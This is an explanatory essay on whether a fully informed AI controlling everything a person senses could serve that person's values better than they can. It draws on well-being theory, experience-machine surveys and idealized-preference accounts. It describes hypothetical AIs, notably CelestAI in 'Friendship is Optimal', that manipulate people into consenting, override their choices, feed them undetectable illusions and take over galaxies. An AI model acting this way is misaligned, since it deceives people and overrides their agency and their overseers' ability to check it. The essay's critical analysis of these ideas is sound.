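# Could an AI that fully models a person's values satisfy them better than the person can?

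## The claim and what it assumes

Value alignment is AI research on making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most of this work deals with systems that misread people or pursue something nobody wanted. A more speculative argument assumes complete success, with an AI that knows everything a person thinks and controls everything they sense. Some people conclude that such an AI could satisfy that person's values better than the person can. Whether they are right depends partly on what machines can do and partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which is a much older philosophical question.

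The historian Yuval Noah Harari has popularised one version of the idea, mostly as a warning. He told an audience at Stanford University in 2019 that he did not realise he was gay until he was 21, and that an AI system could have worked it out sooner, Fortune reported. In the Nautilus interview *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he described an external system that knows people better than they know themselves, predicts their decisions and manipulates their emotions. When the interviewer asked why people should not let computers decide, Harari replied that in some cases this would be a very good idea, and gave driving as his example. Driving is an easy case because everyone in the car agrees on what good driving is. His story about himself concerns a fact he had not noticed, which is a different question from what was worth having in his life.

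Fiction and internet forums have imagined a benevolent version of this AI, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) devoted to giving people what they value. The story *Friendship is Optimal* is one example, though its writer says in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) that it no longer seems a realistic picture of how AI will turn out. Forum writers have also stressed that an AI could understand perfectly what someone means by "fulfil my values" and still have no inclination to do it. The claim is only about what such an AI *could* do, so it assumes the AI's goodwill.

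### The argument and four questions about it

Suppose a person named Ana says she wants to practise the violin on eight evenings in ten, but she practises on two and watches films on the other eight. An AI that fully knows her mind and sincerely aims to serve her values then takes control of everything she sees, hears and feels. What should it do with her evenings?

The argument that the AI would do better than Ana starts from her mistakes. She forgets things about herself, misjudges what she will enjoy, and at seven o'clock gives in to the temptation to stay on the sofa. The AI has none of these weaknesses. It could at least match her by working out the evening she would have arranged for herself and providing exactly that. It could then do better by changing the plan wherever she would have gone wrong by her own standards. Everyone makes some mistakes of this kind, so on this argument the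 AI would satisfy anyone's values better than they could themselves.

The argument is weak where it assumes that the AI can copy Ana's evening without making it worse. The copy is as good as the original only if the same sensations are worth the same to Ana whoever arranged them. If she cares that she did the choosing, or that the people listening to her are really there, the copy is worse, and the AI has to make up for that loss before it can improve on the original.

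The claim breaks into four questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the rest.

- Identification: can the AI find out what the person's values are?
- Delivery: can it bring about what satisfies them?
- Comparison: better than the person by what standard?
- Verification: could anyone, including the person and the AI, tell whether the claim is true?

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out a view called AI Preemptionism, on which users should replace their own reasons with an AI's verdict, rather than add the verdict to them, when the AI reliably tracks the truth in some domain. If the AI outperforms them, full deference gives them the best chance of a true belief. A good enough track record could therefore settle both comparison and verification where somebody can check it. For Ana's values, the record would have to contain cases in which Ana and the AI disagreed and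 somebody established that the AI was right, and it is hard to say who could do that.

A small experiment shows how hard it is to test whether an AI knows a person's values better than the person does. For *AI and My Values* (2026), researchers had a chatbot talk with twenty people, infer their values from the conversations, and present its scores beside their own survey answers. On average, 63.6% of the inferred scores fell within one point of the self-report, and a quarter of the participants preferred the AI's chart to their own. The paper concludes that, as of late 2025, AI could not yet know people's values better than they do. But neither measure could have shown that it did. Scoring the AI against the survey treats the person's answers as correct, so any deeper insight would have counted as error. Preferring the AI's chart is also weak evidence, because some participants found the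 AI's written reasoning so persuasive that they immediately changed how they saw themselves, according to *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026).

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) calls the general pattern an "epistemic authority shift", in which people come to trust a model of someone's mind over that person's own report. People can then make a prediction come true by acting on it. If a system tells Ana she is not really a musician, she may sell the violin, which would make the prediction look accurate.

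### Preferences and values

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time, shown in what they choose or say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) similarly defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and always compares one thing with another. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and would use to judge their own preferences. When Ana picks a film over the violin on a Tuesday, she shows a preference. If she would criticise that choice on Wednesday because she cares about music for its own sake, music is one of her values.

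AI researchers often treat values and preferences as the same thing. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Their sample leans toward preferences because they drew it from papers citing four well-known works, most of them about training AI on human preferences. They also classed 53% of the papers as treating values as static, but the people classifying the papers agreed with each other on this only 51% of the time, so that figure isn't very reliable. Conflating values with preferences has practical effects. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, treats a deep moral commitment the same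 way as a passing taste.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains what is lost when preferences are substituted for values. Formally, a preference is just an ordering of two options, which can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. These can differ. Ana is disposed to choose the film but judges in favour of the violin, and it is unclear which she likes more at eight in the evening. An ordering also carries no reasons, so it gives little help with options she has never faced. The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under separate concepts (is this restful? is it beautiful?), then weighs those verdicts against each other as far as they can, and then decides. In this model, values enter at the first stage and preferences result from the weighing.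 An AI that had only Ana's preferences would have no basis for deciding what to do if, say, her violin broke.

### Complete information and total control

Complete information means that the AI knows every thought, feeling and disposition the person currently has. A disposition is a tendency to react in a certain way in certain circumstances, even if those circumstances never occur. No existing technology comes close to providing this information. Assuming it sets aside practical doubts about data and brain scanning, so that we can see which doubts remain.

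A full model of what a person values now may not include what she will prefer later. Suppose Ana has never considered whether she would rather play alone or in an amateur quartet. Philosophers distinguish such gaps in a person's preferences by how they could close. Sometimes only one answer is available, because Ana already has a settled ranking that she could discover by introspection or inference. The AI could discover it too, and sooner. Sometimes several answers are possible, and it is undetermined which ranking she will end up with. The AI then cannot find her later view by examining her present thoughts, because it is not among them. Other gaps never close, because the person cannot compare the options, as when someone has to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

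A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that the AI knows Ana's dispositions, so it knows how she would respond to anything. It knows, for example, that she would want to join a quartet if she heard a good one in March, but not if she first heard a recording of her own playing. These are facts about Ana now, but they are conditionals, and they leave open which condition will hold. An AI with total control settles that itself by deciding what Ana hears in March, so its forecast of her later values is partly a forecast of its own conduct. The two assumptions therefore seem to interfere with each other, because complete information makes the AI an excellent observer of Ana, while total control means it also shapes the values it is observing.

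Total control is the assumption that the AI determines everything the person senses. It doesn't include the power to rewrite thoughts directly, although what people sense shapes what they think, or power over the rest of the world. If Ana wants her brother to recover from an illness, an AI that controls her senses can make him look healthy to her, but it would need more than that control to cure him. The best-known thought experiment in this area, the experience machine, is about whether the appearance of a thing can satisfy a value. The machine would give its user any experiences they liked.

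### Three accounts of what makes a life go well

Whether the AI does "better" depends on the standard used, and philosophers usually sort the possible standards into three groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes each group and the cases that are difficult for it.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, and J.S. Mill added quality, so that reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of basic animal pleasure. On this account, an AI does better by Ana if it gives her a more pleasant life. That looks easier than what any other account requires, because an AI in charge of her senses can act directly on the causes of pleasure. But Bentham's version implies that a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures would have a better life than an eighty-year-old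 human if it lived long enough, which many people refuse to accept. Hedonism also gives Ana's own values no special standing, so a hedonist AI serves them only if pleasure is what she values. If she cares about playing well but would get more pleasure from films, it shows her films.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they actually get what they want, rather than merely seeming to. The theory's implications depend on which desires count. If only present desires count, an angry adolescent who holds a gun to his own head to spite his mother is better off pulling the trigger. If every fulfilled desire over a lifetime adds to the total, a person can be made better off by being given new desires that are easy to fulfil. Derek Parfit's example is a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the person can always satisfy without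 any trouble. An AI could likewise raise Ana's total by making her crave a film each night and then showing it. Giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life avoids this result and favours the violin. But it also implies that a man brought up in a monastery from childhood, with no idea what other lives are like, should stay there if that is the life he wants. Counting only informed desires addresses his case, but not that of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her.

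Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The phrase "satisfying Ana's values better" is then slightly misleading, since the list is the standard and Ana may disagree with it. Critics call this élitist. One response is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. The claim about AI depends most on whether autonomy belongs on the list. If living one's own life by one's own reflection is itself a good, an AI with total control threatens that good while supplying others, and the others would have to outweigh the loss. An objective list theorist can also grant that the AI would improve Ana's life and still hold that it must not interfere, because a theory of well-being does not by itself determine what people may do to one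 another.

Another theory is closer to the wording of the claim. According to *Books & Papers*, a page on the philosopher Valerie Tiberius's website, people's lives go well to the extent that they succeed in what matters to them emotionally, reflectively and over the long term. Tiberius developed a version of the theory with Jason Raibley, and the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* describes its central idea as having personal values and realizing them through one's own agency. The requirement of agency seriously weakens the argument from copying. If Raibley and Tiberius are right, the AI cannot fulfil Ana's value of music on her behalf and can at most help her to do it.

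### What would an AI that served Ana do?

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) lists six things an AI could align with, and Ana would spend her evenings differently under almost every one. An AI that followed her instructions would hold her to practicing eight evenings in ten, even when she had a fever. One that followed her intentions would let her skip practice when she had a fever, because she meant to allow that exception.

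An AI that followed Ana's revealed preferences, meaning those it infers from her behaviour, would leave her watching films. Researchers often model such choices with a formula in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(β·E[*U*(*c*)]), where E[*U*(*c*)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Ana chooses films four times as often as the violin, so β times the difference in expected utility equals ln 4, or about 1.39. For any positive β, the formula therefore assigns films the higher expected utility, whatever Ana says about the violin.

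Gabriel's next candidate is what Ana would want if she were rational and informed. To use it, the AI has to correct the preferences it observes, and somebody has to choose how. An AI that aimed at her interests might conclude that she needs sleep and company more than either pastime. His last candidate is values, by which he means what the AI morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. This is broader than what Ana cares about for its own sake, and it might also take in the neighbours on the other side of the wall. Each of these AIs could have the same complete information about Ana and still use it differently, so more data about her would not make them agree.

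It is also not obvious which of Ana's two preferences is the mistake. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI might acceptably resist a user's "stated or short-term preferences" for the sake of longer-term flourishing. Ana's stated preference is for the violin and her short-term one is for films, so a policy of resisting both gives the AI no direction. The natural reading is that she is weak-willed and the AI should get her to practise, but she may also be ambivalent, and say "violin" because she likes the thought of being someone who plays. A review of Tiberius's *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the same uncertainty about any conflict between judgement and feeling, which may show that the person is not fully committed to the value, or only that their nature keeps their feelings from matching their judgement.

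An AI could also satisfy Ana's values without any extra practice, by changing her standard for music. Tiberius told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association that one person may fulfil the value of music by playing at a high level and another by appreciating other people's performances, and that someone who can no longer play might be well advised to change her standard. An AI could fill Ana's evenings with concert films until she wanted only to listen, and she would then meet her own standard. But unlike the person Tiberius describes, Ana can still play, and the AI, rather than Ana, would have lowered the standard.

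## Thought experiments in which a machine controls everything a person experiences

Someone who believes the claim can rule out tricks like lowering Ana's standard for music by requiring the AI to satisfy her current values by her current standards. The best case for the claim is then a dominance argument. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. The version below is a reconstruction of how the argument would have to go, not a quotation.

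1. The AI knows everything Ana knows about herself and her situation, and more.
2. It can therefore give her every experience she would have had if it had left her alone.
3. An experience is worth as much to Ana when the AI arranges it as when she brings it about herself.
4. The AI ranks the lives it could give Ana by how well they satisfy her values, and gives her the highest.
5. So the AI never does worse by Ana than she would have done.
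6. At some point Ana would have made a choice that is worse, by her own values, than something the AI could have given her.
7. So the AI does better.

The step to 5 is ordinary mathematics. Write V(x) for how well a life x satisfies Ana's values, *a* for the life she would lead on her own, and *b* for the life the AI ranks highest. If *a* is among the lives the AI can give her, then V(*b*) ≥ V(*a*), because the largest number in a set is at least as large as any other. This requires only that the AI can give Ana the life she would have had anyway and can recognise when something else is better.

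### Can the AI give Ana her own life back?

*a* may not be in the set. Complete information covers Ana's mind, but her life also depends on things outside it, such as whether the neighbours complain about the noise and whether a cellist moves in downstairs. If an AI cut her off from the world and tried to compute the life she would have led, it would also need to know a great deal about her town. Even then, it could give her only the look and sound of that life.

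A defender can repair the argument by letting the AI pass the world through unaltered. The AI still controls what Ana senses, because it could alter what it passes on, but as long as it changes nothing, she plays her real violin to her real neighbours. Her own life is now certainly among the options the AI can give her, and the AI doesn't have to predict it. This rescues most of the argument, but Ana now plays only with the AI's permission, since it would have stopped her if it had ranked films higher. Some people would mind that, as a tenant might mind a landlord having a key even if the landlord never uses it.

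The repair also shows that the risk comes from the AI changing what it relays. If it only relays the world to Ana, it neither harms nor helps her. To satisfy her values better than she can, it has to change something, and each change loses some of what the relay preserved.

### Values about acting and values about the world

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known machine of this kind in 1974. In the passage quoted in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017), you float in a tank with electrodes attached while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that Nozick closed some loopholes when he retold the story in 1989. In this version, you enter for the rest of your life and forget that you did so. Friendly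 beings from another galaxy offer the same machines to everyone else, so you needn't stay out to help people.

Nozick thought most people would refuse, and the notes *Experience machine* list his reasons. People want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a deeper reality than one somebody has designed. He also considered further machines, such as one that would transform you into the person you wanted to be and a "result machine" that would produce the effects you wanted in the world. These machines disturbed him too, because they would be living our lives for us.

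The AI in the claim takes over more than Nozick's machine does. The machine's user picks her own programme, so she makes at least one real choice about her life, but the AI would make even that choice for Ana.

How much Ana loses this way depends on the value. If she wants to learn a difficult piece, an AI that only gave her the sensation of playing it well would give her nothing she wanted. But if the AI presented her with the notes and let her struggle, the learning would be hers, even if the music stand was an illusion. Many achievements, such as proving a theorem or writing a poem, are likewise possible even when an AI controls everything a person experiences. However, the AI cannot both leave the outcome to Ana and guarantee that she succeeds. If it secretly makes the piece easier whenever she is about to give up, she achieves less than she thinks.

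Choosing raises a similar problem when the AI corrects Ana. Suppose that one evening the violin would be better for her than the film by an amount *g*, and that deciding for herself is worth *c* to her. Overriding her helps only if *g* is greater than *c*. For small mistakes it usually won't be, and the AI should let her watch the film. The dominance argument still holds, since an AI that counted *c* correctly would never do worse than Ana, but the improvement is smaller, and it might vanish for a person who cares enough about running her own life.

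The argument is weaker for values about the world outside Ana's senses. If she wants her friend to be a real person who likes her, the sensation of friendship doesn't satisfy that value, however long it lasts. An AI that controls only her senses also can't make her brother recover. An AI with power over hospitals might be able to, and it would then resemble Nozick's result machine, but the claim as stated doesn't include that power.

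The argument depends most on the premise about ranking. It assumes that the AI ranks lives by V, Ana's actual values, but the AI would really be using its own estimate of V. Suppose that estimate is never wrong by more than *e* for any life. The AI may then overrate the life it picks by *e* and underrate Ana's own by *e*, so the life it picks could be worse than hers by up to 2*e*. On a scale from 0 to 100, an AI that was accurate to within 5 points could still pick a life 10 points worse. It could avoid this by leaving her alone unless its estimate favoured a change by more than 10 points. But that rule requires knowing that the error is at most 5, which is itself a fact about how well the AI understands her. So "never worse" follows only if the AI already ranks lives correctly or the size of its possible error is known, and that is most of what the argument was meant to establish.

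A defender might answer that complete information includes the ranking. That is true only if Ana's thoughts and dispositions contain one.

### Friendship is Optimal

*Friendship is Optimal* is a 2012 story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman. According to the plot summary on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, Hanna, the head of a games studio, builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online My Little Pony game. She gives it the single aim of satisfying human values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI discovers how to upload people, which moves their minds into the game as software and destroys their bodies. It needs each person's consent, and by the end nearly everyone has agreed.

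CelestAI pays more attention to people's values than a machine for producing pleasure would. A character called David values starting from nothing, so CelestAI makes him learn magic slowly. Before uploading, he falls in love with Butterscotch, a character in the game, and afterwards CelestAI gives her a neural network of her own so that there is somebody for him to love. In one sense this meets his wish for a real partner. But CelestAI designs the inhabitants of each person's world for that person's benefit, so Butterscotch will not fully satisfy someone who wants to be loved by a person who might have preferred somebody else.

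The dominance argument fails for CelestAI because the words "through friendship and ponies" remove options. A person who wants to go on being human has a life *a* that CelestAI can provide only by leaving them alone, but it never stops trying to change their mind. One man holds out until he dies. CelestAI turns planets and then galaxies into computers to run the game, and wipes out alien species that don't meet its programmed definition of a human. Anyone inside the game who cared about the rest of the universe has had that value violated, and will probably never find out.

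The consent rule does little to protect people. CelestAI cannot coerce anyone, but it can arrange events so that they agree, and their agreement doesn't have to be informed. It gets a businessman called Lars drunk before he accepts, then lets his first month as a pony be so miserable that he asks it to alter his mind so that he will enjoy being one. Lars realises that CelestAI arranged this so that he would want the change. According to the other TV Tropes page, a yes counts even if someone says it in anger.

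One commenter on *a tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super agi* would still choose this world over the present one, because most of what people value seems to survive there, though the commenter does not call it the best possible world. That comparison is a fair test of the claim, which is only that the AI would do better than people do for themselves. But the commenter is judging the world as a reader, who can see parts of it that the characters can't.

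In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, Iceman argues that the story is unrealistic because of how CelestAI is designed. CelestAI has a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, and works relentlessly to raise the score. Iceman argues that language models such as GPT have no such formula. This is a good objection to the story as a forecast, but whether an AI with CelestAI's powers would satisfy people's values doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to build one.

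### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy seriously proposes something similar. He divides value alignment into finding out each person's values, combining them in a way everyone accepts, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks combining them is the hardest part, and perhaps impossible, because people want incompatible things. He proposes skipping that step by having a superintelligence give each person their own simulated universe and keep adjusting it to fit them, so nobody would have to compromise.

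A user's simulated universe could contain danger and hard work if they wanted it, with challenges matched to their ability. Users could undo actions they regretted. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be desirable to make users forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing outside their own mind is real. The other inhabitants might be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences.

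Yampolskiy calls the arrangement "strictly superior" for everyone except those who want other people's values to go unsatisfied. That exception is too narrow. Ana bears nobody any ill will, but she wants to play in a quartet with three people who can hear her. Simulated players with no conscious experience wouldn't satisfy her, and if three real musicians join her universe, the four of them have to agree on what to play. Yampolskiy allows people to share a universe, but accepts that it will then suit each of them less well and that they may need the option of a "divorce". Anyone who values the company of real people, which must be nearly everyone, would therefore still have to compromise.

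He also assumes the difficult part of the dominance argument: that some method will extract people's values accurately, and that the AI will be well aligned and won't tamper with users to improve its feedback scores. If those assumptions hold, personal universes would be a good way to stop people from interfering with each other, but the proposal gives no independent reason to think an AI would know what to put in Ana's universe.

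A proposal from an online discussion of AI safety tries to avoid having to teach an AI what people value. People would describe a pleasant virtual world in advance, in terms of objects and events they already understand, and write explicit rules for how everything in it behaves. A powerful AI would then build the world exactly as described and protect it, and human brains outside the simulation would control the characters. People would have put what they value into the rules themselves, and unlike CelestAI's users, they could read the rules before moving in.

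To get this safety, people inside would give up the ability to change the AI's aims if they later thought of something better, though they could still negotiate with each other. One critic replied that he wouldn't consider any world a utopia unless he could grow wiser in it and his conclusions could make a difference. The proposer accepted that the plan would leave little room for science or for people to alter themselves, and compared it to writing a video game that most people would find pretty good. He meant it as a minimum that would be better than disaster. For Ana, it might be better than a bad life, but it isn't clearly better than the life she has, because the people writing the rules would have to foresee the quartet.

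### What people choose when researchers ask them

Nozick assumed that people would refuse the machine. Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked undergraduates to imagine being told that their whole life so far had been a computer program, fed to their brain in an experience machine, and then asked whether they would like to be unplugged. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education's report on his 2010 paper, 54% wanted to return to their real life when they were told nothing about it, 13% when they were told they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, and 50% when they were told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

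*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that each group had only 24 students, so thirteen chose an unspecified reality, twelve chose Monaco and three chose prison. Just one more student chose the unspecified reality than chose Monaco.

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are simply because they are that way. People who imagine themselves in reality want to stay there, and people are much more willing to stay in the machine when they imagine they are already in it. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still defends this explanation and adds risk aversion. But status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the participants chose to leave the machine for an unknown life, and hardly any would have if only the status quo mattered. Contact with reality doesn't outweigh everything else either, since nearly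 everyone should then have left the machine for Monaco.

In a 2014 study, Dan Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo on people's answers. Participants advised an imaginary stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences had come from the machine. Participants had to ignore the effects on his family and assume that the machine worked perfectly. Of 82 people, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine, while only 16% of 79 people said they would plug into Nozick's original machine, according to Rowland.

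Status quo bias explains less than a third of that shift. Weijers also tested versions in between, and in his slides he breaks the difference of about 40 points into steps. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story added 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and balancing the status quo added 12.

Some of the rest comes from people not accepting the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study resisted its terms, for instance by worrying that it would break down. Another 9% objected that users of the 1974 version come out every two years, which they thought would be depressing. Weijers also counted people who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as letting their imaginations run away with them. This seems unfair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing.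 Philosophers do not seem much better at sticking to the terms. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality showed such failures of imagination, as did 39% of the laypeople who chose it.

Attachment to other people also explains much of how people choose. The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students may have stayed in the machine for a sensible reason, to keep the friends and family they knew. Weijers then ran two online surveys in the United States. In the first, 42% of 140 people thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine that was vastly more enjoyable than real life and contained nobody else. In the second, all their friends and relatives had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68% of 101 people accepted. Much of what looks like attachment to reality may therefore be attachment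 to particular people, though almost a third still refused when those people could not be reached in real life.

Boris's machine life was also far more pleasant than his real one, so someone could recommend it and still think that reality was worth something. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 participants told Boris to choose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this result is badly compromised because participants had no option to answer that the lives were equally good. However, Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. A deeper problem is that when two lives are equally pleasant, even the faintest suspicion that reality matters is enough to decide between them, so the result suggests that most people put some value on reality but can't show how much.

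A 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven comes closest to separating pleasure from illusion. Given a short version of Nozick's story, 29% of participants chose the machine over reality. When a pill replaced the machine, 53% chose the pill. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so they would still see their real friends. A pill is also more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which may explain part of the increase. But if contact with the world explains some of it, that counts against an AI with total control, because it would work by changing what people perceive.

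Philosophers have used these surveys mostly to argue about hedonism. For the claim about AI, the surveys are useful because they show how many people hold values that sensations alone would not satisfy. Excluding the pill and prison scenarios, the share choosing reality ranges from 32% to 90%, depending on the story. Most participants were students or American online workers, so neither figure is a reliable average for people in general. Averages also matter less here than they do for hedonism, because the claim is about satisfying one person's values. If Ana cares only about how her life feels, the machine may suit her even if her neighbours object to it.

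The surveys suggest that people's consent to a simulation may depend on whether they are already in it. Only 16% of Weijers's participants would enter Nozick's machine, while 46% of De Brigard's would stay in one if they were already there and knew nothing about the alternative. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but an AI that put Ana in a simulation before asking her would probably get a more favourable answer than one that asked first, even though it had served her no better.

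### Could Ana check?

Suppose that after a year in the AI's care, Ana wonders whether her brother really recovered. She phones him, and he sounds well. She visits him, reads a letter from the hospital and asks his doctor. But the AI controls everything she senses, so every check shows her only what the AI chose.

According to probability theory, when Ana sees evidence about her brother's health, her new odds that he is well should equal her earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of how likely that evidence is if he is well to how likely it is if he is ill. If the AI would show her a healthy brother in either case, the ratio is 1. If she started at four to one, she should still be at four to one after a hundred phone calls. Her confidence depends entirely on what she believed about the AI before it took control.

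An AI with imperfect control might make a mistake that Ana could notice. A flaw in what it showed her would be real evidence of deception, since an honest AI would have little reason to fake one. She would learn little from finding no flaw, because a skilful deceiver would leave none. A rule against lying would not prevent manipulation either. CelestAI sometimes has to tell the truth, but according to TV Tropes it still manipulates people by keeping to the exact wording of its restrictions.

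Yampolskiy says someone would have to measure whether personal universes were working, and that such measures are hard to design and easy to abuse. He suggests, among other things, asking users from inside the simulation, showing them recordings of themselves once they are outside, letting them try other people's universes, and having other conscious beings review the results. But if the machine controlled everything Ana experienced, she couldn't tell a real exit or reviewer from a simulated one. The students in De Brigard's story had the same problem, because they had to take the word of a man in sunglasses who could have been part of the programme if they had really been in a machine.

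Ana can know some things without relying on her senses. She can check a proof in her head, and she can tell whether she is happy. On a hedonist view, she can therefore feel directly what makes her life go well. But to judge whether the AI has made her life go better than she could have, she would also have to know how happy she would have been on her own, and only the AI is in a position to tell her.

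An inspector outside the AI's control could do better by visiting the brother and finding out whether the three other members of the quartet exist. The AI would have to give up total control, at least over that one channel, to let the inspector report back to Ana, and this would probably be worth it. But even after confirming every fact about the world, the inspector would have to rely on Ana's word, or the AI's, on whether this was the life she valued most.

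The AI knows the truth it is hiding about the brother, but it has difficulty checking the ranking. It could ask Ana whether she is satisfied, but she would be answering after a year of seeing what it chose to show her. It could also run experiments on her, but formal results limit what those can reveal.

In *Friendship is Optimal*, Hanna, who built CelestAI and then uploaded herself, is the person who most needs to know whether it has done harm. Readers on TV Tropes observe that, by the end, one of the things she values most is not having made a terrible mistake. CelestAI could satisfy that value by having done no harm or by showing her a comforting illusion, and Hanna would feel the same relief either way.

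## Whether knowing a person's mind shows what they would value on reflection

The dominance argument works only if Ana's mind contains a ranking of the lives she could lead. Her present preferences are a poor candidate for that ranking, since she chooses films partly because she is tired, and some of her wants may rest on false beliefs, such as the belief that no amateur orchestra would take a beginner of her age. A defender of the claim can appeal instead to idealized preferences, meaning what Ana would want if she were better informed, were more rational or had reflected for longer. If her present mind determines those preferences, an AI with complete information could work them out years before she did.

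Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) gives cases that make it attractive to appeal to what a person would value on reflection. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and he would stop caring about it in that way if he knew. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to swap her holiday tickets until she is back where she started. Harriet wants a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't want that. All three seem to be making a mistake, but a missing fact explains only Alfred's. To resolve the conflicts in Francene's and Harriet's attitudes, someone has to decide which attitudes should change.

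The claim needs some idealization of this kind. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, objects to the view that an act is wrong for a person whenever that person disapproves of it, because on that view nobody could be mistaken and reflection would be pointless. Likewise, if Ana's values were simply whatever she favoured at the moment, she could fail to act on them but could never be wrong about them, and the AI would have much less to improve on.

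### Ideal advisers

Many philosophers use an imagined adviser to describe what a person would value on reflection. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, explains that "full information" accounts equate a person's good, roughly, with whatever she would choose for herself if she could fully understand and imagine her circumstances and the lives open to her. Her "Ideal Advisor" is the version of her who has that understanding.

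In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the adviser has full and vivid information, makes no errors of reasoning, and considers what she would want her actual self to want. Her role as an adviser matters because an Ana who already knew everything would have no use for violin lessons, so if the real Ana copied her informed self's wants, she would cancel her lessons. Railton instead asks what the informed Ana would want for an Ana who still can't play the piece.

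Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action in 1994. He held that Ana has reason to do what a fully rational version of her would want her to do in her actual circumstances. He also thought that all fully rational people would come to have the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances. If he was right, the AI could start from anybody's mind and still reach the right answer for Ana, as long as it knew her circumstances. Railton's account doesn't require such agreement, so it depends much more on the details of Ana's psychology.

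Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommended ideal preference theories as a promising basis for the goals of a very powerful AI. They worried that a machine told to satisfy people's actual desires could do so more easily by rewiring everyone to want to lie quietly on the ground, partly because no possible world could satisfy preferences as incoherent as Francene's. They also quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's warning that people's goals are themselves ambiguous. If so, an AI that read Ana's mind perfectly might only copy the ambiguity, and idealizing her preferences would have to resolve it.

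### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should aim to satisfy people's idealized preferences. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him. His "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew what was inside.

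Fred's case is easy because learning about the box would barely change him. Yudkowsky then makes him a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what computer code Fred would want a superintelligence to run. Fred would need years of education to have an opinion, and he might not recognise the person he had become. If those years had gone slightly differently, he would probably write different code.

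Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how much an AI can trust such an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education before the result seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

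Ana's view about joining a quartet has spread, because it depends on what she happens to hear in March. She is muddled if she misses the violin when she watches films and misses films when she practises. An AI that told her she would rather have practised last Tuesday might be extrapolating only a short distance, since she would probably agree at once.

The proposal corrects more than factual mistakes. Its best-known phrase describes what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and sincerely believes he is doing it to protect others. An AI that examines Fred's mind finds that he really hates Steve, thinks hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Most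 people would agree, but the AI has used one of Fred's desires as a reason to discard another.

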